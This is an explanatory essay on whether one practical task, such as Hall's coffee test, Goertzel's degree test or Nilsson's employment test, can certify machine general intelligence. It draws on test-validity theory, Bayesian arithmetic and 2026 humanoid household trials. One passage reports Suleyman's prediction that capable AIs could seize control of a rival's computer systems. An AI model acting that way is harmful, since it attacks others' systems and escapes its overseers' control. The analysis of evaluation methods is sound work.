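# Can a single practical task certify general intelligence in a machine?

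## The proposed tests and what they are meant to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that matches or surpasses people across most or all cognitive tasks. Most AI programs have done one sort of job, whereas an AGI would apply what it learned in one field to another and solve problems nobody had prepared it for. Several companies are trying to build one, but researchers disagree on how to tell whether anyone has succeeded. Some have proposed a single practical test, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or earning a university degree.

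In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", and in 1976 the statistician I. J. Good expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Newell and Good as a lesson in humility, because by then computers had been beating the best human players for about fifteen years and AGI still looked decades away. Later proposals used chores, study and paid work as tests instead.

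### The coffee test

In a July 2007 interview, Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, predicted that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never". Popular accounts credit him with the coffee test, but he offered only a prediction. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post from the same month, gives his reasons at length. Wozniak thought that making coffee draws on ten or twenty years of a person's learning: how to walk through a house, open a door, turn back after a wrong turn, find the kitchen and recognise what might be a coffee machine. He believed that nobody could program this and that a machine would have to learn it by watching people. The blogger replied that this conclusion does not follow from the difficulty of the task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, never learned chess as Kasparov had, because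 its programmers did the learning and wrote the results into the machine.

Two years later, J. Storrs Hall, a scientist and writer on AI, proposed the test itself when he brought Wozniak's remark to a workshop on a roadmap to AGI at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. His protocol appears in *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a report by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit organisation concerned with future technologies. A robot starts at the door of an ordinary house or apartment, where it must ring or knock and explain itself to the householder, who has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robotics. Once invited in, it must find the kitchen, supplies and equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. The robot may ask questions, and will need to for some details, but nobody may help it physically.

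Hall called this a *pons asinorum* for AGI with a body, after the early theorem in Euclid that traditionally separated students who could go on with geometry from those who could not. The term implies a first hurdle, but Hall also claimed that the test covers most of what AI then lacked, above all the ability to find the problems in a situation as well as solve them. His argument was partly economic. Engineers could store a database of every coffeemaker on the market, but they could not afford to program the movements for every combination of machine, cupboard and cup. Building a coffeemaker into the robot would be much cheaper for anyone who wanted only coffee. He concluded that the only affordable way to pass was to build a robot that could learn household chores in general, much as a ten-year-old could manage most kitchens after a week's practice in different homes. This argument depends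 on what was worth the money to build in 2009, and it weakens if narrow solutions become cheap.

Some people doubted from the start that a robot was the right thing to test. Tim Tyler, whose reply to Hall opens the Foresight Institute's *Is Robo Habilis a gateway to Intelligence?*, argued that building robot controllers is a separate and slow engineering problem, and that games and puzzles measure intelligence more purely. A couple of researchers at the workshop agreed with Tyler, but Hall did not.

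Later versions of the test came with stronger claims about what it would show. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which Hall co-authored, repeated Hall's protocol almost word for word but described what had been a first hurdle as "a Turing test equivalent for embodied AGI". It also required the robot to cope with having knocked at the wrong door, avoid the pets, and work out that a drip pot is usable without its top while a percolator is not. A shorter version, also from 2012, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues, keeps the average American house, the unfamiliar buttons and the coffee in the cabinet, but drops the householder. If a robot could do that, MIRI commented, "perhaps we should consider it to have general intelligence". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's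 the Finish Line?* drops the "perhaps" and treats the coffee test as marking the moment at which AGI "will be achieved". Assembly Magazine reported that Wozniak later challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his own house and brew a perfect cup, which he thought a good goal for some fifteen-year-old.

### Furniture, degrees, jobs and money

The flat-pack furniture test, or "Ikea test", also requires a body. An AI sees the parts and instructions for an Ikea product and has to assemble it by controlling a robot. The press reported the idea in January 2015 as part of a plan to replace the Turing test with a "Turing Olympics" of several events, so its backers did not rely on it alone. A team at MIT had already built robots that assembled Ikea side tables in 2013, and engineers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore later programmed a furniture-building robot in conventional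 code, without machine learning, according to Scientific American.

Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, made the strongest claim in 2012. He would accept that an artificial general intelligence exists, not just that a milestone had been reached, once a robot had enrolled at an ordinary university, attended its classes "in the same way as humans" and earned a degree. By this wording, correct exam answers are not enough, because the robot must also take the classes as students do. MIRI guessed that this would be harder than the coffee test and easier than a test proposed in 2005 by Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research.

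Nilsson's *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* proposed an "employment test", which AI programs pass if they can perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. He took his examples from a public list of job classifications, such as roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, tour guide, computer programmer, and marriage and family counsellor. The Foresight Institute, which reproduced the proposal, noted that "maid and housekeeping cleaner" already includes the coffee test. Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines could do acceptably. He asked colleagues who might call the test far too difficult what they thought human-level AI meant, given that humans do all of these jobs. The test requires only that machines be able to do the jobs, not that anyone actually automate them, because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy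 whips did.

Nilsson's proposal is a practical test but hardly a single task. MIRI, which leaned towards it, imagined a list of important jobs with a vocational exam for each, and doubted that any one human could pass them all. In a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson argued for general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs. He did not want builders to reach the goal by writing special-purpose programs for one job after another.

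Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and later head of AI at Microsoft, proposed a commercial version of the test. Fortune (2023) reported in June on the "modern Turing test" in his forthcoming book *The Coming Wave*, and in July Suleyman (2023) described the task in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*. The AI receives $100,000 and has to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It would research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A human could still give approval at various points, open the bank account and sign the papers.

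Suleyman declined to draw Goertzel's conclusion. He wanted to know what the machine can do, not whether it is "intelligent as such", and a pass would mark "artificial capable intelligence", which he placed between the AI of 2023 and AGI. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that he repeated the challenge in January 2026, requiring the AI to make the money legally and again presenting the test as a milestone on the way to AGI. Yet he expected a great deal to follow from a pass, writing in 2023 that such AIs could also help win elections, run infrastructure and seize control of a rival's computer systems. These predictions concern quite different tasks, and they need evidence as much as a claim about intelligence would.

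In early January 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" to settle whether anyone has built AGI (*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, 2026). He thought that the term had become hype and that Turing's original test could not reliably detect AGI.

### Seven scenarios in place of one test

Adams and colleagues discuss the coffee test in an article that argues for variety. The twelve co-authors, including Goertzel and Hall, thought human general intelligence was too varied for any comprehensive, fine-grained measure. They adopted Nilsson's goal as the endpoint and proposed seven scenarios as milestones toward it.

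In one scenario, a system must learn video games unknown to its developers, using only the picture, sound, score and controller. In another, it works through the grade-school reading curriculum and takes the same assessments as children. In a third, a virtual student joins a real high-school class, and assessors consider its marks, how it approaches problems, how it gets on with the other students and whether its presence affects their learning. Engineers may use software or even hidden human helpers for that student's vision and speech recognition, so that poor perception doesn't cause a good learner to fail.

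To generate tasks, the group listed 14 areas of competence, from perception and memory to emotion and the building of things, and wanted the tasks within each scenario to cover all of them. If a system did well on half of the areas in several scenarios, its makers could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 percent they could say they had almost reached the goal. The group conceded that its list of areas was most likely neither necessary nor sufficient. It also recognized that a long list of tasks encourages developers to build a "big switch statement", a bundle of narrow programs with a selector that picks the right one for each task. Goertzel put his name to this roadmap of many scenarios in the same year that he offered to accept one degree as proof.

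### Two meanings of general intelligence

Most of these writers use "general intelligence" to mean broad competence. MIRI defines it as a capacity for efficient optimisation across domains, and cites Goertzel's formula of achieving complex goals in complex environments with limited computational resources. It usually comes with the ability to transfer learning from one domain to another. Broad competence is a property of a single system, so an investigator could establish it for the only AI in the world by testing it on enough different problems.

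Psychologists often use "general intelligence" to mean the general factor, or *g*, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This positive correlation among scores is called the positive manifold, and *g* is a single statistical variable that accounts for much of it. Researchers calculate *g* from many people's scores on many tests. It describes how those people differ from one another, so a single test taker considered alone has no general factor in this sense.

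MIRI's essay describes a thought experiment in which test scores show a general factor even though the machines tested lack general intelligence. A company bundles the best narrow programs into one "Kludge AI", which is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. The same software is then run on different amounts of hardware. Copies with more computing power do better at many tasks at once, so scores on different tasks rise and fall together and a general factor appears. Yet none of the copies can deal with an arbitrary new problem or carry learning across domains.

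Tests can correlate perfectly even when every system does badly on them. If four copies scored 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent on each of ten tests, every pair of tests would correlate perfectly, though the best copy would still fail four-fifths of the material. Ten identical systems that scored 95 percent on every test would be far more competent, but their results would yield no correlations because the scores wouldn't vary.

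A robot that makes coffee can offer, at most, evidence of broad competence. Finding out whether AI models share a general factor requires many models and many tests, but the answer could affect how much an observer can infer from one success about untested tasks.

### The vocabulary of testing

Schools face the same difficulty when they set a final examination in mathematics. They want to know how well each pupil understands mathematics, but they can observe only the pupil's performance. An attribute that cannot be observed directly, such as this understanding, is called a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting the mark as a measure of the construct. It applies to a particular interpretation of the mark rather than to the exam itself, so a mark that gives good grounds for thinking that a pupil has learned this year's syllabus may give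 poor grounds for thinking that she would make a good engineer.

If a mathematics exam covers only algebra when the course also included geometry, it misses an important part of what the school wants to measure. This flaw is called construct underrepresentation. If the questions are written in long, difficult prose, slow readers lose marks for reasons that have nothing to do with mathematics, and the scores contain construct-irrelevant variance. Tyler's complaint about robots was of this second kind, since a robot with a clumsy gripper can fail a task even when its reasoning is good.

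Reliability is the consistency of a score when someone repeats the test with other questions, on another day or with another marker. A mathematics test is unreliable if a pupil scores 80 on Monday and 45 on Thursday with no change in her ability. A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, such as reading speed instead of mathematics. A criterion is an outcome outside the test that the score should predict, such as first-year marks in an engineering degree. Convergent evidence is a strong correlation between the test and other measures of the same construct, such as a different mathematics test. Discriminant evidence is a weaker correlation with measures of other constructs, such as knowledge of history.

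In these terms, Nilsson comes close to using the criterion itself as the test. He tests whether machines can do people's jobs by having them do the jobs, so he doesn't need to infer a hidden attribute. Suleyman does much the same with making money, at least until he turns to elections and infrastructure. Goertzel and, more cautiously, Hall treat a visible success as evidence of a construct. They therefore need a separate argument for construct validity, because making a cup of coffee or earning a diploma doesn't provide one.

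Much of that argument can be taken for granted for a human graduate. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in an essay for the OECD, points out that the designers of human tests wanted to distinguish between people or judge their fitness for a task, and assumed that the test takers share the basic features of human intelligence. An employer who reads a diploma relies on that shared background without noticing, and assumes that the graduate can also find the office, follow a conversation and remember yesterday's instructions. Each of these abilities would have to be established separately for a machine.

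## Writing out the inference from one pass to general intelligence

Anyone who watches a robot make coffee and concludes that it is generally intelligent has taken several steps at once. Specialists in educational testing have a method for separating them. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, observed that the literature on validity gave testers much more guidance on how to collect evidence than on which evidence a particular test needed. He proposed that they first state in detail what they take a score to mean, and then look for evidence on each claim in that statement. For the coffee test, the full argument has six statements:

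1. The robot found the kitchen, made coffee and served it.
2. Under the rules of the test, this was a pass.
3. The robot would usually pass in other kitchens too.
4. It would also do well at other kinds of task, including many that have nothing to do with kitchens.
5. It has general intelligence.
6. Someone should act on that, for instance by paying out a prize or letting the robot work unsupervised.

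Kane's framework has names for most of the moves from one statement to the next, and *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to the framework, defines four of them. Scoring turns an observation into a score. Generalisation treats the score as a reflection of performance across the test setting, which here means kitchens. Extrapolation treats it as a reflection of performance in the world outside the test, and implications are the decisions that people base on it. The coffee argument also needs a move from the fourth statement to the fifth, because its conclusion is about an attribute that nobody can observe.

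### Evidence for the early links

Scoring even a cup of coffee requires rules fixed in advance and judges who apply them the same way. The rules must settle whether a robot passes if it serves the coffee lukewarm, makes a good cup but breaks a mug, or asks the householder forty questions. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the same framework, lists the selection and training of raters among the evidence for the scoring link. Scoring can go badly wrong even in software, where the computer records every event. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an examination of ten popular benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI agents, which are programs that carry out jobs in several steps. Agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of one set of airline-booking tasks.

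How well success in one kitchen predicts success in others depends on sampling. One kitchen is a sample of one, and if the robot's makers chose it, it is probably an easy one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for large language models, gives an example from mathematics. The AIME, an American competition for school pupils, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's success on those problems would not predict its success with larger numbers. A demonstration kitchen with the coffee machine already on the counter and a full jar beside it has the same fault. In the review, 12.3 percent of benchmarks took all their items from readily available data, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

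Even if a robot passed the coffee test in a thousand kitchens, that would be no reason to think it could fill in a tax return. To infer success at other kinds of task, testers need to know how strongly it correlates with success at the test task. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) places this question at "the very heart of score meaning". It also points out that lifelike tasks take a long time, so testing one in depth leaves less time for the breadth that a conclusion about a construct requires. In the coffee test, almost all of the time goes to depth.

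Establishing a correlation between tasks also requires many test takers. Investigators who have only one robot must either test it directly on the other tasks or show that it belongs to a population of systems in which coffee-making correlates with the other abilities. When testing people, they can rely on a century of data about how abilities correlate in human populations.

### Which definition, and what caused the pass

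Even if the robot did well at many other tasks, whether this amounted to general intelligence would depend on the definition, and definitions are a weak point across AI research. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 percent of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions concerned something with many possible meanings or no clear one. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

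A framework from June 2026 shows how much can turn on the choice of definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, rates definitions of AGI as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent judges could agree on the result of a test based on the definition;
- whether the definition requires breadth;
- whether it is explicit about the system setting its own goals;
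- whether it specifies a standard of comparison, such as the median adult or the expert;
- whether the rule keeps the same meaning over time.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from a verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change the rule.

Aguilera Briones then used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to judge a common claim under several definitions of AGI. The claim was that generative AI already counts as AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. If AGI means superior performance on a chosen set of tasks, the claim could succeed. If it means matching the educated adult across the whole range of human cognitive abilities, the claim failed, because the models had severe gaps, notably in storing long-term memories. The claim also failed under a definition based on how efficiently a system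 learns new skills, since the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24 percent of a set of novel puzzles that people find easy. Aguilera Briones reached no verdict under a definition based on replacing human workers, for lack of evidence about jobs.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and presents the exercise as a demonstration rather than a validation. The models it covers are also out of date. Better models might pass under more of the definitions, but people would still have to agree on which definition to use before a result could be conclusive.

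Hall's protocol for the coffee test does well on some of these criteria, because a robot can plainly fail it and its rules on help are explicit. But it is narrow, since it requires only one chore. Its rules have also changed from version to version, so a robot that passed one version might fail another.

Even an agreed definition of general intelligence would not establish whether general intelligence helped the machine make the coffee. In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. Kane and Messick treat validity as how well evidence supports an interpretation of the results, whereas Borsboom and colleagues treat it as a fact about the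 test, whether or not anyone has evidence of it.

The causal view sets a demanding standard for the coffee test, because it requires differences in general intelligence to produce the differences in robots' results. Suppose one robot passes because it learns quickly from whatever it meets, and another passes because its makers trained it on films of ten thousand kitchens. If robots' results depend mostly on how much film they were trained on, the test is a poor measure of general intelligence, even though the fast learner has some.

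A further difficulty is that general intelligence cannot meet the causal condition if it is only broad competence. To say that a system succeeds at most tasks is to summarize its successes, and a summary cannot cause any of the successes it includes. To meet the condition, general intelligence must be something in the system that helps produce those successes, such as an ability to learn or plan.

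In reply to those who prefer the simple definition, Shepard (2016) said that simplicity should not be an end in itself. She argued that validating a test is essentially testing a theory, so nobody should be surprised that it is complex. She also objected to changing the meaning of "validity" after testers had taught policymakers, citizens and the courts to use the word in high-stakes decisions.

On either view, an investigator of the coffee test should next find out why the robot passed, which a film of it pouring coffee does not show. Messick thought that directly studying the processes behind test takers' responses might provide the most illuminating evidence. Investigators could rearrange the cupboards, bring in a coffee machine designed after the robot was trained, or check whether the robot's plan changes sensibly when the milk has run out.

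### Supported links that do not join

The final link, from an attribute to a decision, depends on consequences and values that no score measures. Someone might accept that a robot is generally intelligent and still refuse to leave it alone with a toddler. Conversely, a café owner who wants coffee made can ignore the fourth and fifth statements and try the robot behind the counter for a month. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls this "replacement" because direct evidence from the place of use makes the longer argument unnecessary. That evidence doesn't confirm the argument, so the owner's satisfaction would not establish that the robot has general intelligence.

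Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, repeats the maxim that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Caban suggests that it can be even weaker, because losses accumulate. If three stages of an evaluation preserve 70, 80 and 75 percent of the valid signal, at most 42 percent remains at the end (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75), which is less than the worst stage alone would leave. Caban offers this as a heuristic, not a theorem. Reynolds, who is mainly concerned with arguments assembled from separate studies, asks the more basic question of whether the links form a chain at all. Good grounds for moving from A to B and from B to C do not automatically give good grounds for moving from A to C.

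This can happen when "B" means different things in the two studies. Reynolds imagines a language model that answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when the examiners supply the materials, and a law firm whose lawyers catch 99 percent of the invented citations in drafts by an AI research tool. Even if both figures are accurate, a fifth of the finished legal memos will be defective if the tool overlooks a controlling case on 20 percent of requests and the lawyers do not search for missing cases.

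To detect such gaps, Reynolds compares five things at each join: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The coffee argument could easily fail this check. One study might find that a robot passes in fifty kitchens, and another that language models which write good plans for household chores also do well in law and mathematics. Inferring from these two studies that the robot would do well in law leaves a gap, because the object changes from a robot to a language model and the outcome from a cup of coffee to a written plan.

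The argument can also fail when all five match. In another of Reynolds's examples, reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors in drafts from several AI systems. If the best systems mostly make errors that reviewers tend to miss, that average overstates how well review catches those systems' errors. Similarly, suppose that among a hundred household robots, the ones that make coffee well also tend to cope with unfamiliar repairs. The pattern might still mislead us about one of these robots if it had trained on little except making coffee. Training exposure, meaning how much a system trained on the test's items or very similar material, can make performance on the test a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

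Reynolds concedes that Kane's method already has room for these assumptions, and claims only to make the search for them systematic. The underlying problem is older than testing. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that every emerald examined so far fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. In the same way, a run of successful cups fits "this robot is generally intelligent", "this robot is good in kitchens" and "this robot is good in kitchens like those it trained on" equally well, and more cups from similar kitchens will not distinguish between them.

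### Too little of the construct, and too much of other things

Messick held that two threats are present in every assessment. One of these, construct underrepresentation, is easy to see in the coffee test, because a robot can pass without doing arithmetic, following a written argument or remembering anything from the previous week. It may use some language and planning, but only as much as the chore requires, and reading the label on a coffee tin is weak evidence that it can read a contract.

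Construct-irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. The slow reader in a mathematics exam and the robot with a clumsy gripper both score lower because of what Messick called "construct-irrelevant difficulty". He called the opposite "construct-irrelevant easiness", and gave the example of a sight-reading examination in which the piece happens to be one the musician has practised for years. The performance may be excellent, but it is no longer evidence of sight-reading. The same problem arises when a robot has trained in the test kitchen or a copy of it. Messick warned that lifelike tasks are especially prone to this problem because real settings are full of clues, and testers must decide which ones a test taker may legitimately use.

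Such decisions depend on the construct. Messick noted that skill in explaining mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers counted it as part of a broader construct, "mathematical power". The same applies to the old quarrel between Tyler and Hall over robots. If general intelligence means reasoning, a robot's clumsy hand is a source of error, but if it includes acting competently in the physical world, the test should also measure the hand's control system. The café owner should count every dropped cup against the robot, because he or she only wants to predict how well it will work.

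### The best case for a single task

Defenders of a single task can argue that it isn't narrow, because one chore combines many abilities. To make coffee, the robot has to see, move about, talk to the householder, search for things, handle objects and recover from its own mistakes. A serious failure in any of these makes it fail the task. A total score from many separate tests can hide such a failure, because high marks on some may offset low marks on others.

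The stronger part of the defence is that no narrow system could pass. AI researchers have long used the term "AI-complete" for problems that supposedly cannot be solved without solving all of AI. They borrowed the idea from the theory of computation, where a problem is "NP-complete" if it belongs to a class called NP and every problem in that class can be translated efficiently into it. An efficient method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give an efficient method for the entire class, and mathematicians can prove this by giving the translations.

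Nobody knows how to convert other problems into the problem of making coffee, so a robot that can make a cup cannot use that ability to complete a tax return. The claim that a household chore is AI-complete is thus a conjecture about what engineers will manage to build, and such conjectures have failed before. Machine translation often appeared on lists of AI-complete problems, but programs that could do little except translate came into everyday use.

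Hall's version of the defence is more careful, since he argued only that a narrow solution would cost too much. That makes the value of a pass depend on how often narrow systems succeed, and Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

P(general | pass) = P(pass | general) × P(general) / P(pass)

The left-hand side is the probability that a system is general given that it passed. P(general) is the probability that it is general before the test, and P(pass) is the share of all candidates, general and narrow, that pass.

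Suppose that 500 of 10,000 candidate robots, or 5 percent, are general. If 90 percent of the general robots and 1 percent of the 9,500 narrow ones pass the coffee test, 450 general robots and 95 narrow ones pass. A pass then raises the probability that a robot is general from 5 percent to about 83 percent. If 30 percent of the narrow robots pass instead, the successful group contains 2,850 narrow robots and the same 450 general ones. The probability after a pass is then only about 14 percent, even though the general robots make coffee as well as before.

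These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rates. With the same 5 percent starting point, a pass raises the probability of generality above 50 percent only if fewer than about 4.7 percent of narrow systems pass, and to 95 percent only if no more than about one in 400 do. If narrow systems pass 30 percent of the time, an observer who first gave the robot an even chance of being general would end at 75 percent. Two people who start with different estimates can therefore reason correctly from the same demonstration and still disagree.

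Repeating the test probably adds little evidence, because a narrow robot that passes once has probably been built for kitchens and will probably pass in the next one too. If it does so 90 percent of the time, as a general robot would, the second pass adds nothing. If the second pass were independent of the first, it would raise the 14 percent to about 32 percent. An unannounced task of a quite different kind would be more informative.

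### Why announcing a test weakens it

Before anyone proposes a coffee test, engineers build narrow robots for other purposes, and one that could find a stranger's kitchen and use it would be a fluke. Once the test is famous, some teams build robots to pass it. They can film thousands of kitchens, practise in rented houses and choose a gripper that fits the handles of common machines. The 1 percent rate for narrow systems therefore applies before the test is announced, and something like the 30 percent rate may apply afterwards.

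Choosing which results to publicize has a similar effect. A robot with a 1 percent chance of passing on each independent attempt has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in fifty attempts. Viewers who see only the film of a success should use 40 percent as the chance that such a robot would produce it.

Chess had all the features of an announced test. When Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958, the only known strong chess players were people, who could also hold conversations, learn trades and find their way home. The natural assumption that playing well required such abilities was therefore based on a population with no purpose-built chess machines. Chess then became a public target, and in 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. The team behind Deep Blue won the prize in 1997. Their machine used chips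 designed for chess and examined around 200 million positions a second. It drew on a library of openings that grandmasters had helped prepare, and it would have needed new programming to play draughts.

The chess example weakens the case for estimating the narrow pass rate from human beings. It does not prove that a narrow machine will also pass the coffee test, since a kitchen is far more varied than a chessboard. Hall tried to improve the estimate with an economic argument, but assumed that builders wanted only coffee. A company that expects investors and newspapers to treat a pass as proof of AGI has reason to spend far more than the coffee is worth.

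### What a failure shows

In the example where general robots pass 90 percent of the time and narrow ones 1 percent, a robot that fails has about a 0.5 percent chance of being general, down from 5 percent before the test. This drop depends almost entirely on the assumption that general systems seldom fail.

The assumption is doubtful because a general system might have no body, or one that cannot climb the front steps, just as a paralysed person of great intelligence could not carry the cup. Suppose that only 20 percent of general systems can pass, while narrow systems still pass 1 percent of the time. A pass is then fairly informative, since it raises the probability of generality from 5 percent to about 51 percent, but a failure is almost useless as evidence because it lowers that probability only to about 4 percent.

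Failure therefore counts strongly against generality only if every general system, or nearly every one, should pass. Hall's original claim came closer to meeting this condition than later versions, because he proposed a first hurdle only for AGI with a body. Even when a robot fails, testers need to find out why. If the gripper dropped the cup, they should repeat the run with a better gripper before drawing conclusions about the robot's intelligence.

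## Running a household task as a measurement

Fitting a better gripper and repeating the run changes the test, and somebody must decide whether the rules allow it. Household tasks leave many such decisions open, and together they can change a score substantially. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported Stanford University's finding that robots fail about 88 percent of household tasks. *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison* (Bernard, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the robot maker Figure counted 237 complete successes in 420 attempts, or 56 percent, in homes its humanoids had never entered. In November, *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues, 2026) reported a 91 percent success rate in unfamiliar homes for HALO, Apple's system for controlling a humanoid.

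Figure's and Apple's results differ partly because the companies set different tasks, none of which was making coffee. Figure's robot had to put away every one of 13 to 15 toys, fold four towels or make a bed. Apple's had tasks such as walking to a named object, sitting on a chair or pushing a box.

### Whose kitchens, and what the robot has seen before

If the robot's makers pick the homes, they can avoid narrow doors and awkward coffee machines and still report the results truthfully. A fairer procedure is to freeze the robot's software, draw addresses at random from a list of willing households, and keep them from the team until the day of the test. The sample still covers only people who agree to let a robot in, and their kitchens may be larger or tidier than average.

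Figure's trial partly achieved this. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary of the company's account, explains that the robots used each home's own sofa, bed and folding surface. Figure obtained the toys, towels and bedding separately, and an AI model and then a person checked that none of them had appeared in the training data for the chores. This excludes familiar objects, but it samples the towels Figure obtained rather than the towels people own. A coffee test that supplied its own objects in this way would leave out the unlabelled tin and the machine with a broken lid.

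Keeping the test home out of the training data may matter less than expected. *π0.5* (2025), a report by the robotics company Physical Intelligence on its model of the same name, compared versions trained in different numbers of homes. The version trained in about 100 homes did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained in the test home itself. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulation, where success at sitting on a chair rose from 43 percent with one training room to 81 percent with 100, then only to 84 percent with 1,000. A robot trained in enough homes may handle a new one fairly easily, so a test of learning also needs unfamiliar machines or an unfamiliar chore.

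Figure called its results "zero-shot", meaning without practice on the test cases, but Park points out that only the homes and objects were new. The company had trained the model on the same three chores in other places, and it used a separately adjusted version for each chore. All three versions came from one pretrained model, but the arrangement still somewhat resembles the "big switch statement" that Adams and colleagues feared, with a person choosing which version to run.

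The Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 reported in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that no test chore made up more than 1.90 percent of Index, the collection of human behaviour on which Figure pretrained the model, and that Index was growing by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate, one day adds 50,400 hours, 1.90 percent of which is about 960 hours. Testers should therefore ask for the hours of practice as well as the percentage. They should also ask where the recordings come from. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure announced a data partnership with Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 residential units. A test flat from the same landlord could share its layout and fitted kitchen with flats in the training data.

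Some robots have had a lot of practice with coffee in particular. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day producing training data by steering a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee.

At least one company has already trained robots for publicly announced household tests. The roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges for humanoids, and eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* recounts how the makers of π0.5 attempted them with a later model. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch. He said that in training, a person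 steers a robot through the task hundreds of times and a model learns from the recordings.

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) put the average reliability across these challenges at around 52 percent. They added that the company had collected under nine hours of task-specific data for most of the challenges. In the key task, the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to them that it had trained on those same locks.

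### Help, time and what counts as a cup

Hall's protocol bans physical help but allows questions, and the answers can solve much of the task for the machine. "Milk, no sugar" only states a preference, but "second cupboard on the left, and lift the handle before you pull" tells the machine where to look and how to open the door. Testers should agree beforehand on what the householder may answer, and publish a transcript.

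Remote steering is harder to spot, because the robot looks the same on video whether or not someone is steering it. Rivière and Denain judged that one company's plant-watering robot did not appear to work autonomously, and noted that another company's cleaning robots needed remote operators for many unusual cases. An observer could sit with the company's staff during the test, or the rules could forbid a network connection. HALO can work without a connection because the robot carries all the computers it needs.

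Preparation is also a form of help. In some cooking demonstrations that Rivière and Denain reviewed, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. Under Figure's rule, an attempt ended and counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Yet 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a company film in which a person hands the robot the basket for the toys. That counts as help if finding a container is part of the chore.

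Time limits matter mainly because they determine how many tries the robot gets. Figure allowed one minute per toy and three per towel. If a robot picks up a coffee pod on half of its tries, it has a 50 percent chance of succeeding with time for one try and a 97 percent chance with time for five. Hall wanted to see robots cope with problems, so a coffee test should permit second tries, but the report should state how many the robot needed. Slowness itself is a smaller defect. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, which may not bother an owner who is out of the house.

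The task can be nearly trivial if pod coffee counts, and a team that is free to choose will use pods. The robot then only has to insert a capsule, close a lid and press a button, because the manufacturer has already ground and measured the coffee. A drip machine requires it to fit a filter, measure out a sensible amount of coffee and fetch water from the tap.

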